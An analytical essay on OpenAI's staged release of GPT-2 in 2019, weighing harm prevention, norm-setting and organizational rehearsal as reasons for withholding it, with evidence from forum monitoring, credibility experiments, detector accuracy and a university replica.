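# How to judge early caution in releasing AI models: harm avoided, norms set, organizations prepared

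## GPT-2's staged release and the three reasons for it

Machine learning researchers have usually shared their results, often with the code and the trained model, so that others can check the work and build on it. According to Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, leading early figures in the field created this custom deliberately. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, departed from it in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version because of possible misuse. It then released the model in steps over nine months.

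GPT-2 is weak next to anything in common use today, and at the end of the nine-month staged release OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused it. Yet the decision was still in dispute in 2025. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company and Miles Brundage, a former policy chief who had taken part in the release discussions, gave conflicting public accounts of it that year. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it is about what a cautious release is for.

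### What GPT-2 was

GPT-2 predicts the next word in a stretch of text. According to OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, the company trained the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To get pages of reasonable quality, OpenAI followed only links posted on the discussion site Reddit that had received at least 3 "karma", Reddit's approval score.

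Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. During training, the network predicts the next word of a passage, and the training procedure shifts the numbers slightly according to whether the prediction was right. After enough rounds, the predictions are good enough to generate text. A user supplies a few opening lines, and the software repeatedly draws a next word from the predictions and adds it to the text.

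None of this was new in kind. GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of OpenAI's earlier model GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. The novelty lay in how well the text held together. Shevlane, in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with OpenAI staff, reproduces the best-known sample. Given two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued with a plausible news story, complete with a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. (The story also described the unicorns as four-horned.)

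OpenAI was fairly open about GPT-2's limits. It estimated that the model produced reasonable samples about half the time on subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and said that results on technical or obscure subjects could be poor. The estimate is loose because OpenAI didn't explain what counted as reasonable or how it had counted. Known faults included repetition, abrupt changes of topic and passages about fires burning under water. On a standard test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, GPT-2 scored 70.7%, against a previous record of 63.7% and a human score above 92%. It could also answer questions, summarize and translate to some extent without being trained for those tasks, though specialized systems did much better at all of them.

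### What OpenAI withheld, and for how long

In February OpenAI released the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, along with a technical paper and the code for sampling text from the model. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the three larger versions.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model without its developer. They are also expensive to produce. Shevlane describes a trained model, in crude terms, as the product of code, data and computing power, and puts the computing cost of reproducing GPT-2 at roughly 25,000 to 50,000 dollars. A person who downloads the weights avoids that cost and most of the skilled work. The other withheld items mattered less, because the training text came from the public internet and, as Shevlane notes, the public code repository contained some of the code necessary for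 training.

OpenAI had no release schedule at this point. It promised to discuss its strategy again in six months, and a reader in February could fairly have concluded that the full model would never come out. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" only in May, in an update to the announcement, and MIT Technology Review described the update as a revision of the company's stance. Staged release means publishing a family of models in steps, usually smallest first, with time between steps to study the effects. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, explains that larger versions carry more risk because they produce coherent text more reliably, and that experience with a smaller version can inform the decision about the next.

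| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Size as first announced | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper, sampling code |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training text, a baseline for detecting generated text |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | First version of OpenAI's report, a model contract for sharing unreleased systems |
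| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A detection model, an updated report |

Both columns of sizes describe the same models. They differ because OpenAI's early parameter counts were wrong, as the company acknowledges in the notes to its code repository, *gpt-2*. The older figures often appear in articles from 2019. By the corrected counts, the first three releases were about 8%, 23% and 50% of the full model's size.

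OpenAI treated the later releases as conditional. Before the May release, it considered factors including how easily people could get coherent text out of each version, how soon others were likely to publish something similar, and whether there were signs of misuse. It judged that many groups could already train a model like the medium one. In August, OpenAI expected to publish the full version within a few months but said that a finding from a research partner, or malicious use of the version it had just released, could change the plan, though neither did.

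### Why published weights cannot be called back

When a developer publishes a model's weights, strangers can download them. The developer can later remove the file from its own website, but it cannot reach the copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on openly released models, explains that people can copy the model, modify it, host it themselves and pass it on, all out of the developer's sight.

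Under restricted access, the developer keeps the weights and lets selected or monitored users run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several such arrangements, from a chatbot on a phone to an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's machines. In each of them, the developer can tighten a filter, close an account or shut down the whole service. OpenAI (2024) reported in a submission to a US government agency that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were abusing its later models. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the same models on their own hardware.

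While the larger versions of GPT-2 were still unreleased, OpenAI gave restricted access to researchers at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Partners were barred from sharing the model or using it commercially and had to report to OpenAI every four weeks. Either side could end the agreement on 30 days' written notice. OpenAI offered partners the model itself, a secure interface for sampling from it, or both. Access through the interface was easier to reverse because OpenAI could switch it off, whereas getting back a copy of the model depended on the contract and the partner's honesty.

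Restricted access can also fail outright. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Still, a developer can release a withheld model later but cannot take back one it has released. This makes delay look like the safe choice under uncertainty, which is a large part of its appeal. The argument has two limits. First, Crootof points out that nobody can fully predict how any piece of research will be misused, so a strong enough version of the argument would delay a great deal of useful work. Second, a developer controls only its own copy. OpenAI conceded in February that other researchers could replicate the withheld model by rebuilding it independently, and could publish the result. Once somebody does, withholding the original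 achieves very little.

### Three reasons for holding a model back

The most familiar argument for withholding GPT-2, the harm-prevention rationale, is that holding a model back stops or delays its misuse. Suppose that in March 2019 a spammer wants to generate thousands of different phishing emails, messages that trick people into handing over passwords. With only the smallest version available, the emails come out garbled, and the spammer gives up or has to wait. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) note in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that even a delay can make a real difference if defenders use it to prepare, as is common practice in computer security.

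According to the norm-setting rationale, holding a model back establishes a publication norm that others will follow when it matters more. A publication norm is a shared expectation about when, how and to whom researchers release results and models. On this view, stopping a spammer in March 2019 matters far less than making it standard practice, by the time far more capable models exist some years later, for researchers to ask who might abuse a model before they upload it.

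The rehearsal rationale is that holding a model back lets an organization practise decisions it will have to make about stronger models. OpenAI, for example, had to negotiate at length over a contract for lending outside partners an unreleased model whose failures were mostly comic. If it later needs such a contract quickly for a more dangerous system, it can start from this one.

OpenAI discussed both misuse and publication norms in its first announcement of GPT-2. It most clearly described its caution as practice in a 2025 post, *How we think about safety and alignment*, which Brundage disputed.

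Each rationale gives a different standard for judging the release afterwards: whether it avoided harm, established norms, or prepared organizations. These standards rest on different beliefs, so people who agree about GPT-2 itself can disagree about the decision. Whittlestone and Ovadya separate beliefs about risks (how much damage misuse could do, and the downsides of restricting release), about efficacy (whether restriction would reduce misuse) and about future needs (whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon). The harm-prevention rationale holds only if the danger is real and the restriction works. The other two can hold without either condition if more dangerous systems are on the way, so someone who thought GPT-2 harmless and expected a replication within weeks could still consistently support withholding it.

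At least one person came close to that position. Shevlane interviewed Buck, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build very advanced AI safely. Buck did not expect the direct effects of releasing GPT-2 to be very bad, but he supported the staged release as an early attempt to improve the field's habits before more dangerous systems existed. Reactions in the wider community divided partly along these lines. *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, a short retrospective from CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, reports that many machine learning researchers saw the staged release as a bid for publicity and as harmful to academic openness. People in AI policy mostly approved of the effort to develop norms "even if this particular work was not especially risky". The critics were also defending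 a norm, the existing one of openness, which they thought OpenAI was eroding.

So a delay that prevented no harm may still have set a norm. A delay can also clearly succeed at avoiding harm while doing almost nothing to set norms or prepare the organization. For example, a company might quietly shelve a model that a fraud ring was about to use. If the company announces nothing, no other laboratory changes its behaviour. If one executive made the decision on instinct and left no written procedure, the company is little better prepared for its next decision.

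The last stage of GPT-2's release was easier to justify as a demonstration of staged release than as a way to stop spam. Other groups had released larger language models between August and November, which weakened any protection that the remaining delay could offer. OpenAI kept to its sequence anyway, explaining that it wanted to give the community a test case of a complete staged release.

The aims can also conflict. A norm spreads only if people hear about it, so a developer that wants to set one has to announce that it is withholding something dangerous. That announcement also reaches people who might want it. Solaiman and colleagues found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 on the public forums they monitored, and attributed it to press coverage of the original announcement.

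Anyone judging the decision has to choose among these standards or combine them, and decide how much evidence is enough. Each standard calls for different evidence. Assessing harm avoided means estimating what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February 2019. Assessing norms means looking at what other laboratories did next, and whether they did it because of GPT-2. Any evidence of preparation would come from how OpenAI and others handled stronger systems years later.

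## Finding out which reasons were given, and when

By 2025, everyone arguing about GPT-2 knew that the feared misuse had not followed its release. Knowing this can lead people to credit OpenAI with whichever aim turned out well, or to judge it only by the one that achieved nothing. Judging the decision fairly therefore means first establishing what OpenAI was trying to do, using the documents of the time in date order, and then asking whether it worked.

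### The reasons OpenAI gave in 2019

In its announcement of 14 February, OpenAI said it was not releasing the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing, none of which depended on a future, more powerful system.

Other parts of the announcement did look ahead. OpenAI called both the decision and its discussion of it "an experiment", and said it was not sure the decision was right. It was more confident that AI researchers would eventually have to deal with publication norms in certain areas. Researchers in biotechnology and computer security had long been debating whether to publish work that others could misuse, and OpenAI hoped that GPT-2 would serve as a "case study" for AI. It also quoted its own charter, written nearly a year earlier, in which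 it had predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. OpenAI suggested that GPT-2 might be an early instance of this.

When OpenAI conceded that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and publish the result, it claimed only two benefits for withholding the model: fewer organizations would initially be able to publish one like it, and the AI community would have more time to discuss the implications. Limiting the number of organizations helps prevent harm, though only modestly. More time for discussion could be valuable even if the delay prevented no misuse.

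In the May update, OpenAI added that it hoped to use staged release and sharing with partners for later models too. This is an early sign of the rehearsal rationale, but it came three months after the decision that the rationale is supposed to explain.

In November, OpenAI completed its staged release of GPT-2 as a test case that it hoped would help developers of future powerful models. By then, others had published models at least as large, two of which Shevlane describes. Two graduate students at Brown University published a replica of the full GPT-2 in August, and a team at the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September, with controls that made it easier to steer towards a chosen kind of text.

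The last stage fits norm-setting better than harm prevention. By late September, further delay kept very little from a spammer, but a demonstration of staged release keeps most of its value when a replica appears. It may even become more instructive, since other developers who try staged release will probably face replicas too.

The fit isn't perfect, because OpenAI gave harm-related reasons in November as well. Its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the next largest 6.72 and the medium one 6.07, and OpenAI said that the small gap between the two largest models made it more inclined to release the full one. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it thought that publishing the weights would help people working on detection. These reasons explain why OpenAI felt able to release the full model,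 but not why it had kept to its sequence once the sequence protected so little. It may simply have been waiting for its partners' results.

OpenAI also later made its release strategy sound a little more planned than it had at first. In November it referred to "our original staged release plan", although in February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. Even a company's own account of its reasons, written nine months later, needs checking against what it wrote at the start.

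### What people told Shevlane

Shevlane's thesis is useful because public statements leave out a good deal. He conducted 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021, most about an hour long, and collected thousands of tweets. He spoke to OpenAI staff and to researchers at universities and other companies, most of whom appear under pseudonyms.

He met some interviewees at conferences and found others by sending bulk emails to people who had written conference papers, so the sample was not random. Most of those he emailed did not reply, and he suspects that those who did were unusually interested in AI risk or in publication. Some interviewees seemed to see him almost as a journalist and became defensive. He also states that the thesis is not a study of OpenAI's internal decision-making, to which he did not have unrestricted access. The interviews can show that some OpenAI staff had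 a particular motive, but not how many shared it or which motive was decisive.

Cameron, a senior OpenAI employee, recalled that staff experimenting with GPT-2 during 2018 wondered whether they had made "deep fakes for text". People told him not to release it before the US midterm elections in November, he said. Around the turn of the year, he used GPT-2 to produce fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. His colleagues became more alarmed when he posted samples for them. If his memory is right, the warning about misuse was at least partly sincere.

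But Cameron also called the decision to withhold "a symbolic thing", and Robin, a member of OpenAI's policy team, agreed that it was partly symbolic. Cameron expected progress to keep speeding up. He argued that "we" had to start changing publication norms while the effort still looked like "a big joke" in order to be ready to change them in five years, when it would be very important. His "we" could mean OpenAI, which would make the decision a rehearsal, or the whole field, which would make it norm-setting. He seems to have meant mainly the field, since he was talking about norms.

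He also mentioned a competitive motive, which OpenAI left out of its announcement. In a January 2019 blog post about a related system, Google researchers had named generating long, realistic articles as an exciting application. Cameron and his colleagues assumed Google would release its work in the normal way, and they wanted to frame the subject first.

These conversations took place after the decision, so hindsight may have shaped them, as it may any recollection. But Cameron was speaking in about 2020, well before the argument of 2025 gave anyone a reason to recast GPT-2 as a lesson about AGI. Earlier evidence points the same way. In 2018, Brundage and many co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, asked in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* whether researchers should withhold or delay certain findings for security reasons. One co-author, by then at OpenAI, told Shevlane that "talk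 is cheap" on publication norms and that acting is harder. In Shevlane's summary, GPT-2 presented a problem that needed a solution, and caution about releases was an existing idea that needed a case to apply it to.

People outside OpenAI who also held back models often had different reasons, which did not always include a belief that GPT-2 was dangerous. Rowan Zellers led a project at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI to build a fake-news generator called Grover, and initially held back its largest versions. He told Shevlane that he was not worried about them, but that an immediate public release might "rub people the wrong way". An interviewee at the AI company Hugging Face said that publishing a large copy of GPT-2 would have been unfair to OpenAI, because Hugging Face had borrowed heavily from its work.

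In June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish his model unless someone changed his mind. He had assumed that OpenAI was restricting information out of corporate greed. Jack Clark, then head of OpenAI's policy team, called him and went through the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published. This shifted Leahy's view somewhat, but he still leaned towards publishing. Then he spoke to Buck, the researcher who supported the staged release because it would encourage good habits in the field. Leahy changed his mind at once and did not publish the model, which turned out to be much worse than the original. This is only one case, but the norm-setting argument persuaded him after the harm-prevention argument had failed to.

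### The dispute of March 2025

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI described a change in how it expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive. AGI is roughly AI that matches or surpasses people at most kinds of intellectual work. OpenAI used to expect it to arrive at a single moment, when systems would jump from solving toy problems to changing the world. A developer who expects such a jump can't learn much from current systems as they are, so it can only practise by treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that this was its approach to GPT-2.

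OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is gradual in this way, developers learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and studying how people use it. The company calls this iterative deployment and concluded that, on this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

In the passage about GPT-2, OpenAI said that it had been more cautious than the model's apparent power called for, and that this was because it expected AGI to come suddenly. In the same sentence, it still gave malicious applications as its reason for initially withholding the model. Readers nonetheless took the passage as an admission that this worry had been excessive, and Nolan reported it that way.

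Brundage had a personal stake in this history because OpenAI lists him as a co-author of the February 2019 announcement and as first author of the May update. He praised most of the 2025 post but objected strongly to its treatment of GPT-2. He wrote on X that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He added that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution, and that none of this had rested on thinking that AGI would be discontinuous.

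He also worried about how OpenAI might use the story. If people remember GPT-2 as a false alarm caused by a mistaken theory, he feared, anyone who wants to delay a later model will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company will "just keep shipping". According to Nolan, OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment and Brundage declined to add anything.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, took a third position in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that the concerns about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight. He recalled that critics in 2019 wanted the full model published immediately, when nobody knew what the effect would be. There turned out to be none, but in his view the purpose of iterative deployment is to find that out safely. He thinks drawing the wrong lesson from GPT-2 would be dangerous, because AI capabilities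 are growing exponentially and a developer that waits to observe harm before reacting will react too late.

Mowshowitz agrees with Brundage that GPT-2 was an example of iterative deployment. He also calls it a "phase change" in what AI could do and expects more such jumps. OpenAI had linked practice to sudden progress, and learning from release to gradual progress. Although Mowshowitz expects jumps, he supports releasing in steps, provided that developers use the steps partly to work out when to stop. He is wrong, however, to say that OpenAI tested the theory while it could still turn GPT-2 off, because it could only decline to publish the next version.

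His article also reproduces OpenAI's passage in slightly different words from those now on the company's website. In his copy, the caution is "disproportionate" and OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. The current version has "outsized" and "initially didn't release". OpenAI most likely edited the post after he copied it. The word "initially" makes the passage more accurate, because the company did eventually release the model. Because posts can change in this way, anyone reconstructing a developer's reasons should save dated copies.

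Evidence from 2019 supports part of OpenAI's account. When OpenAI's staff withheld GPT-2, they were openly unsure how dangerous it was and were thinking about later systems. Shevlane adds in a footnote that OpenAI's background motives had more to do with AGI and threats to human survival than its release procedures reflected. He also quotes Cameron on "discontinuous jumps in capability", moments when the future "lurches into your present". But the quotation appears on its own at the start of a chapter about GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, and Cameron may have meant surprising improvements between one model and the next. OpenAI did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI in its February, May and November posts. Cameron argued for acting early because progress was fast and would get faster, which could happen without a sudden jump.

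Brundage has the stronger argument about the premise, though he also overstates his case. The May update, with its plan to evaluate the effects of each stage, does resemble iterative deployment. The February announcement resembles it much less, since OpenAI had no schedule for releasing anything more. "None of it" is also a strong claim about a whole company's motives. Brundage can speak for himself and for the discussions he took part in, but some colleagues may have had AGI in mind without writing it down.

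The two accounts also conflict less than the dispute suggests. A company can practise for stronger systems without believing they will arrive suddenly, and one that expects steady progress has good reason to try out a contract or a review procedure early. The evidence supports OpenAI's claim that its caution was partly about the future, but gives very little support to the theory of sudden AGI that OpenAI attached to that claim six years later.

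### Are the other two reasons excuses?

A sceptic could argue that OpenAI warned that GPT-2 could be misused, and that when no misuse appeared, its defenders said the real aim was to change norms. If norms hadn't changed, the defenders could have said that the decision gave OpenAI practice, a benefit outsiders can't check because it happens inside the company. On this reasoning, the decision was right whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous, and even if every other laboratory ignored it, so no outcome could count against it.

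People can also invent reasons for less caution after the fact. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that OpenAI's 2025 post seemed to offer justifications for future actions that might not match the company's past safety standards. So the objection applies to any retelling of the GPT-2 release, whether the teller wants more caution next time or less.

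The best protection is to credit only aims that the developer stated beforehand. Norm-setting passes, because OpenAI announced it on the first day, before anyone knew whether misuse would follow. Rehearsal passes only in part, because OpenAI's statement that it hoped to reuse its methods came in May 2019, after the decision but before the outcome was clear. Practice for a sudden AGI fails, since it appears in none of the three 2019 posts. This rule applies only to credit for good judgment. If OpenAI learned something unplanned from GPT-2, that is still a reason for other developers to try staged release, but it does not show that OpenAI reasoned well in February.

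Even an aim stated beforehand can be so vague that almost any outcome would meet it. OpenAI hoped for a "case study" that would lead to better discussion, and a company that announces it is withholding an AI model because it may be dangerous will almost certainly start a discussion. OpenAI never specified what would have counted as failure, so anyone judging the decision has to define it, preferably using only what people knew in 2019.

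Harm prevention could be said to have failed if someone published an equivalent model within a few weeks, or if the withheld versions were no more useful to a spammer than the small one OpenAI had already released. For norm-setting, Cameron spoke of needing new norms in five years, which gives a rough deadline. The attempt failed if developers in about 2024 were still publishing much stronger models without first asking who might abuse them. Rehearsal would have failed if OpenAI, faced with a more dangerous system, had no usable procedure and nobody who had done the job before. Each of these results was possible in 2019, which answers the charge that no outcome could refute the two rationales.

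A developer could still get around the rule by announcing so many aims that it is bound to achieve one, so each aim needs to be judged separately. Success in changing norms, for example, would not make the prediction about misuse more accurate.

### Signs that separate the rationales

A developer can announce one aim and pursue another, so its conduct is a useful check on its statements. The three rationales imply different behaviour in at least three situations that outsiders can partly observe.

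| What to look for | If the aim is harm prevention | If the aim is norm-setting | If the aim is rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does restraint end once a comparable model is public? | Yes, and soon, since waiting no longer protects anyone | Not necessarily; the developer may want to complete the demonstration | Not necessarily; staff may still be learning from the process |
| Does the developer publish its process? | Only if this helps defenders | Yes, because others need something to copy | Not necessarily, but it keeps an internal record |
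| Does it build staff and procedures? | Enough for the model in question | Enough to explain and promote the practice | Yes, and it uses them again for later models |

The evidence on why OpenAI ended its restraint with GPT-2 is mixed. OpenAI kept to its sequence of releases and published the full model about eleven weeks after the Brown students had published theirs, which is slow for a developer that cares only about misuse. Yet Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to release.

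OpenAI's publication of its process is much clearer evidence of norm-setting. It gave its reasons at each stage, described what had influenced them and shared a draft of its contract with partners. In July 2019, by contrast, Facebook declined to publish the model behind Pluribus, a poker-playing system, reportedly because people could have used it to cheat online. Shevlane describes this as one of several decisions that large companies made quietly. It looks like an attempt to prevent harm and little else.

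Some release processes are only partly public. Before releasing its own model, Salesforce consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, and worked through the organization's list of questions about the consequences of publishing research. Salesforce posted the questions online, but when Shevlane asked for the answers, the researchers told him they were confidential. Another laboratory could therefore use the same questions, but it would not know how Salesforce had weighed the considerations they raised.

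Staff and procedures are harder to interpret from outside. OpenAI already had a policy team before it announced GPT-2, so the team's existence doesn't show whether the release was a rehearsal. In April 2019, two months after the announcement, one of the team's members alarmed Cameron by pointing out that they were "nowhere near" having enough research to make good decisions about the larger versions. OpenAI was evidently working out its procedure as it went along. Its later reuse of staged release is better evidence. In 2021 it released CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in stages. When Shevlane asked why, Robin replied that the reasons were basically the same as for GPT-2, namely that OpenAI was unsure how people might misuse it.

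## Judging by harm avoided

OpenAI's first stated reason for withholding GPT-2 was that people might misuse it, so the obvious test of the decision is how much misuse the delay prevented. Measuring this means comparing what happened during the nine-month delay with the counterfactual, or what would have happened in those months if OpenAI had published the full model in February 2019. The calculation is simple, but most of the numbers for it are hard to find.

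### The calculation

Take each month of the delay in turn. Estimate how many incidents of misuse would have occurred that month with the full model public, and subtract the number expected with whatever was available anyway, such as the smaller versions of GPT-2. Then add up the differences and multiply by the average harm an incident does:

*harm avoided = sum over the months of delay of (misuse with the full model public − misuse with what was available anyway) × average harm per incident*

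Only misuse that needed the full model counts as harm avoided, because a spammer who can't get that model may use the medium one or write the spam by hand.

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that publishing the full model would have led to 2 extra incidents a month, half of which would have happened anyway with the smaller versions. Withholding it then prevents 1 incident a month. After six months, somebody publishes a replica nearly as good, so the original gives misusers only a 10% advantage over the replica. Withholding the original for three more months prevents 0.2 incidents a month.

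| Period | Incidents a month with the full model public | Incidents a month with what was available anyway | Avoided a month | Months | Total avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the replica | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| After the replica | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |

The delay prevents 6.6 incidents. If each would have done 10,000 dollars of damage, it saves 66,000 dollars.

If people had been a hundred times less interested in misusing GPT-2, the total would drop to 0.066 incidents, or roughly a one-in-fifteen chance of preventing a single one, and the saving to 660 dollars. The timing of the replica matters much less. If it had appeared after one month instead of six, the original total would have fallen from 6.6 to 2.6. Whether the delay was worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how often people would have misused the full model if they had had it. Nobody had a good estimate of this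 base rate in February 2019.

Some of the inputs are observable. The dates on which OpenAI and others published their models are public. Researchers can test how much better the full model was than the smaller ones at a task a misuser might care about, and investigators can count the incidents with the smaller models that come to light. But nobody can observe how many incidents the full model would have caused between February and November 2019, and without confirmed incidents, nobody can measure the average harm per incident.

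The formula also leaves out what happens after the delay. Harm may be lower for years if defenders used the time well, or higher if they needed the model to build their defences.

### What OpenAI found on the forums

OpenAI got its evidence about actual misuse mainly by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. It also consulted security experts and defence and intelligence officials.

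Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential misusers into three tiers by skill and resources. People in the lowest tier have little of either and may have a political motive or just be curious. People in the middle tier can program moderately well and could build a malicious product, such as a tool for posting spam. The top tier consists of "advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as hackers who work for a state.

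OpenAI found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, including a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse. The discussion had died down by mid-May, and those who took part seemed to understand little about machine learning. By November, OpenAI had seen discussion of using the model for spam and phishing but no code or documentation for doing it. Programmers had built bots that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and Discord. OpenAI thought the bots could be abused but saw little immediate risk.

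This method uses public discussion as an early sign of private work. That is reasonable for amateurs, who often ask each other for help, but it's a poor way to find a state agency. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it could not devote significant resources to such groups. It also mentioned that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but did not describe what they had done.

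That blind spot should have little effect on the estimate of harm avoided. A well-funded state group could have trained a comparable model itself, so its misuse would have been about the same whether or not OpenAI withheld its copy, and it mostly cancels out in the subtraction. Solaiman and colleagues likewise expected staged release to affect mainly the low and middle tiers, where their monitoring worked best.

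The timing of the monitoring is a more serious limitation. OpenAI reported these findings on the day it published the full model, so they cover only the period before the public had it. They help to estimate misuse of the smaller versions, but not how much misuse the full one would have added.

### How convincing the text was

Experiments can partly fill that gap by comparing different sizes of GPT-2. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain, a student, ran several experiments for OpenAI's staged release and later published them with Brundage. In the first, they had GPT-2 continue a New York Times story about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship from its first sentence or two. They recruited about 500 people for each model size through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and asked each person to read one text and rate its credibility.

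The researchers chose the texts by hand, as a propagandist might generate a batch and keep the best. OpenAI's report describes the selection in one place as the most readable three or four of 20 texts, and in another as the best two or three of 25. About 66% of readers found the chosen texts from the medium version credible. About 75% found those from the two larger versions credible, which was statistically similar to the real story's rating.

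These figures seem to conflict with OpenAI's August 2019 statement that 72% of one group found GPT-2's text credible, against 83% for a real article. The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the published version of the research, largely explains the difference. Only one round of the experiment included the original article, so the 83% presumably comes from that round. The three generated texts in that round were apparently all from the medium version, because the appendix assigns the other two rounds to the larger ones. The 72% is then most likely the score of one of those texts, while the 66% is an average for the medium version. The magazine article that first reported the 72%, reposted as Majalla's *Not Your Father's Bots*, opens with a GPT-2 paragraph that the appendix also lists under the medium version.

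If this is right, the August figures are weak evidence of what OpenAI was preventing. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it had already published the medium version in May, so the 72% measured what any propagandist could already do. The figure is also imprecise, because only about 125 people read each text in that round, which gives a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points.

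The texts were worse than you would expect from the percentages. In one, an ambassador talks about "legitimate game-show celebrations" in North Korea. Another says that DPRK, the abbreviation of the country's official name, stands for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. The appendix gives this as an example of the errors the researchers screened out, but the text containing it is listed among those that readers saw. Every generated text also began with one or two genuine sentences from the newspaper. The ratings therefore partly reflect how carelessly people read in an online survey, although they may read just as carelessly on social media.

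In a follow-up study without hand-picking, OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three versions, and a program stripped out advertisements and similar clutter. For each version, 200 people read a random story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. OpenAI cited the resulting scores, out of 10, in November. The small gap between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, though 19 readers gave the full model top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the large version.

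Once OpenAI had published the large version in August, then, withholding the full model denied a propagandist very little. Withholding could have prevented the most harm between February and May, when the public had only the smallest version, but nobody measured the gap in quality between that version and the full model.

A credible story is not necessarily a harmful one. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) found that people were largely unable to tell GPT-2's text from human writing, but that reading it did little to change their views on foreign policy. One author worked for OpenAI, and the company provided early access to the model under a non-disclosure agreement, though Kreps paid for the study from her own research funds. The finding about policy views, at least, does not support OpenAI's warning.

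### How well software could detect it

The harm from generated text also depends on whether websites can recognize and remove it. In November 2019, OpenAI published a detector that identified the full model's text with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI had tested it on 5,000 human-written samples and 5,000 generated ones, each about 350 words.

A real website would not have equal numbers of generated and human-written posts. Suppose 1% of a million posts are generated, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 generated posts but also flag 49,500 written by people, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, and in November it warned that 95% was too low to rely on a detector alone. At 99.9%, the detector would catch 9,990 generated posts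 on the same website and wrongly flag 990.

Even the 95% accuracy applied only to an opponent who made no effort to hide. Accuracy fell for shorter passages, to roughly 90% at 70 words, and many social media posts are shorter than that. It also depended on how the user had set GPT-2 to choose words. The model can always pick from the few most likely next words or occasionally choose an unlikely one, and a detector trained on text produced one way sometimes did no better than chance on text produced another way. A misuser could also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on a chosen kind of writing. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simpler detector fell from about 84% to 76%.

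OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found a more promising approach. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and ran the results through a detector built from Grover, the fake-news generator. The detector missed most of the generated texts but rarely flagged human writing, so an investigator has reason to suspect an account if even one or two in every hundred of its posts are flagged. Judging whole accounts this way avoids much of the false-alarm problem, but it works only against people who post a lot.

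Detection improved during the delay. In May, a simple detector scored only 74% on the full model's unrestricted output. But OpenAI published its better detector together with the full model, so websites couldn't use it to prepare before the release. If OpenAI had released the detector a month or two earlier, the last stage of the delay would have been easier to defend as protection.

### The replica from Brown University

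Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the Brown University students who published a replica of the full model in August 2019, had no previous experience with language models. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they adapted Grover's code and rebuilt OpenAI's unpublished training text from the brief description in OpenAI's paper. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000, and Google provided the computing power.

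On most standard tests, their model predicted unseen text about as accurately as OpenAI's. Those tests don't measure usefulness to a spammer, but there is no obvious reason a model that predicts text equally well should write much worse spam.
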